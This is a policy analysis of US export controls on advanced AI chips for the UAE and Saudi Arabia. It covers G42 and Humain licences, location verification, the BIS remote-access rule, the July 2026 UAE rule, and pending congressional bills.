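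Another weakness is that IFP did not say how much warning inspectors should give before a visit, though it would let BIS ask for records at any time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal background, sensibly argues that the "periodic" audits allowed by that bill should be random or at very short notice, because an operator who knows the date can fix or hide problems beforehand.

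### What location verification can show

Location verification can check chips between visits. A secure server in a known place sends a short message, or ping, to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometers of the server. Western China is more than 2,500 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a server in Abu Dhabi would wait at least 25 milliseconds for a reply from there.

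A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion or a smuggler could have delayed it. To make a chip in China appear to be in Abu Dhabi, someone would have to extract the secret key that identifies it and have another device near the server answer in its place. Burga thought that perhaps only a hostile state with physical access to the chips could do this for thousands of them. In the Gulf, a state-linked company would have that access, which supports SemiAnalysis's call for in-person inspections.

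A smuggler could more easily take the chip offline. The chip would then stop confirming its location, which would show BIS where to investigate but would not prove that anyone had moved it. If many chips stopped confirming their locations at once, BIS would still need an inspector to find out whether they had left the country or lost power.

The method is also coarse, with an accuracy that Burga put at tens to hundreds of miles. That is good for privacy and enough to distinguish the UAE from China. It may not be enough to distinguish Abu Dhabi from Dubai, about 80 miles away, so the method could not fully enforce IFP's ban on moving chips from the approved site. It also doesn't show who is using a chip, so a GPU in Abu Dhabi running jobs for a customer in Shanghai would pass every test.

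IFP wrote that Nvidia had already implemented location verification on its Blackwell chips. In March 2026, however, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

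The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By mid-November it was not yet law, and senators were considering adding it to the annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December. The committee's version would give Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips and would let it choose the mechanism. On-site audits would be enough to meet the requirement. The act could therefore lead to location checks like those IFP wants for high-risk countries, or to something closer to a physical count of server racks.

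This choice affects IFP's own forecast, because Adamson and colleagues cited the act as an example of the strong enforcement behind their 31-to-1 scenario, in which China tries to smuggle chips and fails.

### Closing the remote access gap

IFP conceded that Chinese customers could rent chips even through US-operated cloud, and such rentals were generally legal for years. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet.

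The Remote Access Security Act, a bipartisan bill of April 2025, would extend the main export control law to cover remote access. It does not appear to have become law. In June 2026 two House members, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, still described chip rental as a loophole when they introduced a separate bill, the Cloud Security Act. That bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help companies that want to report a customer, but companies could still choose not to ask customers questions.

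BIS then acted without waiting for Congress. Its rule of 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that, when BIS announced the rule, Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

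The threshold is 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, or 0.3 percent of the computing power G42 was reportedly going to receive each year. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among linked data centers. The rule also applies if a center takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Centers that already had such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or risk losing access to future exports.

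The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule goes further on large Chinese customers than IFP's list in Appendix A. It requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, while IFP's list includes only a general assurance about use. A front company with well-hidden owners could still pass the ownership check.

There is also an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The same chips can often train other kinds of AI models, so an operator relying on the exemption would need a way to know what its customer was running.

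## What conditions did the US government impose?

In November 2025, the Commerce Department first let G42 and Humain buy chips, subject to security conditions that it did not publish. In July 2026, it exempted G42 from chip licences until at least April 2027, but Humain still needs them.

### The first licences

According to press reports, the first approvals under the Emirati deal came in October 2025 and covered only chips for American companies' projects in the UAE. Approving those projects first is consistent with IFP's preference for US-operated cloud.

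The Commerce Department did not approve chip sales to G42 and Humain until 19 November 2025, when it allowed each company to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). At 2.5 H100s per chip, 35,000 chips are equivalent to 87,500 H100s, well above the AI Diffusion Framework's basic allowance for a whole country. But Humain announced the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as Commerce had approved for it.

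In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS "is engaging" with the companies about these requirements and would monitor compliance. The present tense suggests that officials were still settling some details when they announced the approvals. Commerce does not appear to have published the requirements since. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* raised the idea of publishing them as part of a clear roadmap for chip exports to the Gulf.

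The conditions went beyond security. Just Security noted that the Commerce Department had reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges.

### G42's account of its safeguards

G42 says it meets US export requirements through a compliance system it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, offers some indirect support. It says that certain unnamed UAE companies had built compliance systems to meet US demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion under earlier approvals. The firm expected these systems to shape what the US government would ask of other companies in the region.

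The unpublished conditions therefore probably had some substance. Assessing how well G42 meets them would require an inspection report, or at least the text of the conditions to compare its system against.

### What arrived

Adamson said on 6 May 2026 that none of G42's chips had been delivered. Just Security wrote in July that a "first batch" had reached the company before that month's rule change, but gave no number or date. The batch may have arrived in the nine weeks between her remarks and the rule change, or Adamson may have missed an earlier delivery. Either way, G42 seems to have received few chips in the first year after the deal.

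Humain's first chips came sooner. Just Security reported that Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, a month after the approval, and that some Saudi government services were reportedly using them. Adamson was talking about G42, so the two accounts don't conflict.

Humain has also bought from Nvidia's competitor AMD. In late August 2026, the companies announced that a system with AMD's MI355X chips was running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). This means that customers abroad were already using chips in the kingdom remotely, and the companies did not have to identify them in the announcement.

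In October, Humain and Nvidia announced about 27,000 more chips with 84 megawatts of capacity, starting before the end of the year (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, 2026). An unnamed American customer was to get 50 of those megawatts (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The November 2025 approval would cover 27,000 chips, but it is unclear how much of it Humain has already used, or whether newer chips would count for more against it. Humain would almost certainly need new licences for the larger deployments it plans from mid-2027.

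As of late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi were still due to start operating that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Just Security estimated that the 35,000 chips in G42's licence would use about 100 megawatts, half of this first stage. American companies could bring in some of the remaining chips under their own approvals. Since July, G42 has also been able to buy more chips without a licence.

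### Attacks on the data centers

Iran turned out to be a more immediate danger to the Gulf's data centers than smugglers were. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, Iranian drones and missiles struck data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE. According to Just Security, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and Iranian missiles hit its data centers in Bahrain again in July after a ceasefire collapsed.

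Anti-diversion terms do not protect data centres from an Iranian strike, and no licence condition can bind Iran. IFP's proposed security plan covers physical security, but guards and fences are meant to stop intruders. US-operated cloud facilities are no safer from attack, as Amazon's experience shows. A strike could also make diversion harder to detect, because inspectors might struggle to tell which missing chips had burned and which had been stolen.

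The attacks also affect the wider argument for building in the Gulf. If American companies come to depend on computing power there, an enemy could cut it off even if the chips' export status did not change.

### The July 2026 rule

BIS adopted much looser export rules for the UAE in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which took effect on 10 July. The rule moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes many of America's closest allies in Europe and Asia.

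For most A:5 countries, BIS does not enforce a licence requirement for advanced AI chips. It made an exception for the UAE, where chips still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on a new list, called Supplement No. 8. Exporters can ship chips to these buyers without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
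- G42 and Core42, its cloud computing company
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

The government agencies and American companies, but not G42 and Core42, can also use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers many other sensitive goods, including some military ones.

Other companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not give the Defense Department a role in these decisions, although some of its officials had doubted G42. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, is not on the list, but BIS promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving it.

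The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In the rule's preamble, BIS said they would have to reapply if they had not "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis noted that BIS did not define the phrase. It could mean moving the headquarters, selling a majority of the shares or registering a new parent company in Delaware, and these would give Washington very different amounts of control.

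BIS justified the change mainly by the UAE's value as a partner, citing its status as a Major Defense Partner, its help during the American campaign against Iran, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. On diversion, it argued that the UAE had become a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods and that a BIS export control officer there worked closely with the Emirati authorities. These points are relevant, but BIS did not say what had changed since November, when it still considered special security requirements necessary for G42.

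Critics suspected other motives. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company tied to the Trump family. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule. Just Security reported that Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman of G42, had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the Trump and Witkoff families before the November approvals. It suggested that such ties may have helped the UAE but did not show that they were decisive.

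The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 14 July. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress the same day that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Framework. BIS had promised a replacement in May 2025. Without one, the government can keep making separate arrangements for each country, as it did for the UAE.

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in his prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He asked to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and the number of enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. Twenty-five officials are very few to cover the whole world, especially if BIS is going to rely on checks after delivery instead of licences before it.

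### Two readings of the rule

Just Security described G42's new access to American AI technology as "near-unfettered". Companies like G42 could buy millions of chips without the security conditions that applied to earlier shipments. The rule also removed limits on remote access from China, because those limits had been part of the licences.

Lawyers read it more narrowly. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) objected to press coverage that described chips and military goods as licence-free for the whole country. Morgan Lewis stressed that an unlisted Emirati company still needs a licence, and so does a listed one that wants to pass its chips to an unlisted user. Listing also does not override the rules against exports for prohibited uses or to prohibited users. An exporter can break those rules by going ahead while aware that a violation is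 highly likely.

The lawyers are right about who can get the chips. Just Security's phrase "companies like G42" is too broad, because state-owned companies do not qualify automatically and even MGX still needs licences. But Just Security's reading seems closer to the truth for G42, because the rule sets no limit on how many chips G42 can buy and lists no security measures it must take. The general rules forbid G42's suppliers from knowingly helping a prohibited user, but they do not require regular reports from G42's data centers that would help BIS find such a user.

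Remote access is harder to judge. A company in Shanghai that rented chips from G42 would not be on the list of approved end users. But BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, so such a customer might not count as an end user. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access has dealt with much of this problem for large Chinese customers. Just Security's warning, published four months before the rule, was stronger then than it is now.

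Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company has an obvious interest in the rule, and a reason to behave well until April, since Commerce may soon have to decide whether to renew its approval.

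### IFP's measures beside the US terms

The table compares IFP's proposals with the terms for G42. "Unknown" means Commerce has not published enough to tell, and "dropped" means the July rule omits a requirement that existed in some form in November.

| IFP's measure | November 2025 licence | July 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Security plan | Required in some form, details unknown | Dropped |
| End-use assurances | Unknown | No special assurance, but general end-use rules apply |
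| Ban on moving hardware | Unknown | No fixed site, but transfers to unlisted users need a licence |
| Notice of changes | Unknown, perhaps part of the reporting | Not required |
| Records and reporting | Reporting required, details unknown | Special reporting dropped, ordinary export records remain |
| Audit rights | BIS monitors compliance, inspection rights unknown | No special right |
| Government-grade security | Unknown | Not required |
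| Location verification | Unknown | Not required |
| Action by the partner government against smuggling | Unknown | BIS praises existing Emirati controls but adds no requirement |

The full text of the November conditions is not public, so they could be strict or weak, and they might include all of IFP's measures. The July text is public and contains very little of what IFP proposed. It is unclear whether the November conditions still apply to chips that G42 received under its licence.

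The rule also conflicts with IFP's proposal that buyers certify they would use the chips only for approved commercial purposes, because BIS now lets the Emirati armed forces buy them without a licence. IFP wrote its conditions for a commercial export program, so it may not have considered sales to a defense partner's military, but its wording excludes them.

### G42's search for an American owner

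By September 2026, G42 had begun looking for a way to keep its approval. It was in early talks to bring in an American company as majority shareholder and was also considering a new entity in the United States, according to 东方财富网's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026). It had not made a final decision.

An American owner would give the US government more legal power over the company, which Just Security counted as a possible benefit. But the data centers would still be in Abu Dhabi, and a change of shareholders would not by itself add inspections or customer checks. The benefit would depend on whether the new owner ran the data centers, as in the US-operated cloud that IFP prefers, or only held the shares.

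Just Security expected Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same treatment as the UAE. No formal Saudi request seems to have been reported by early December. Morgan Lewis thought the UAE rule would be the template if Washington extended such terms to other partners.

### Congress

After the July rule, two House Democrats, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks (2026), wrote to the administration to ask which changes in Emirati conduct or policy, including toward China, had persuaded Commerce that the UAE no longer posed a diversion risk. They also asked for the text of any export control agreements between the two governments, and requested answers by 2 September. A full answer would provide much of the information missing from the table above.

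Congress may also change the law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding several chip export bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). This was the last approval the measures needed to be included, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, and the text was expected within days.

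The bills are mainly about China, but the Chip Security Act could matter a lot for Abu Dhabi. The security requirement in the House committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, does not appear to exempt chips that need no licence. If that wording becomes law, G42's chips would again need some check against diversion, though perhaps a fairly light one.

In June, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) that would exempt "trusted" US companies from chip licences outside China and other embargoed countries, provided they kept ownership and control of the chips. The companies would have to check their customers, meet security standards covering remote access, and undergo yearly audits or attest that they complied. The proposal is close to IFP's preferred arrangement, and stricter on customers than Appendix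 A of its filing.

Mast would also have required these companies to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Emirati shareholders would not have disqualified G42, because Mast's ownership limit applied only to investors from China and other countries of concern. But even as an American company, G42 would have needed at least as much computing power in the United States as in all other countries combined.
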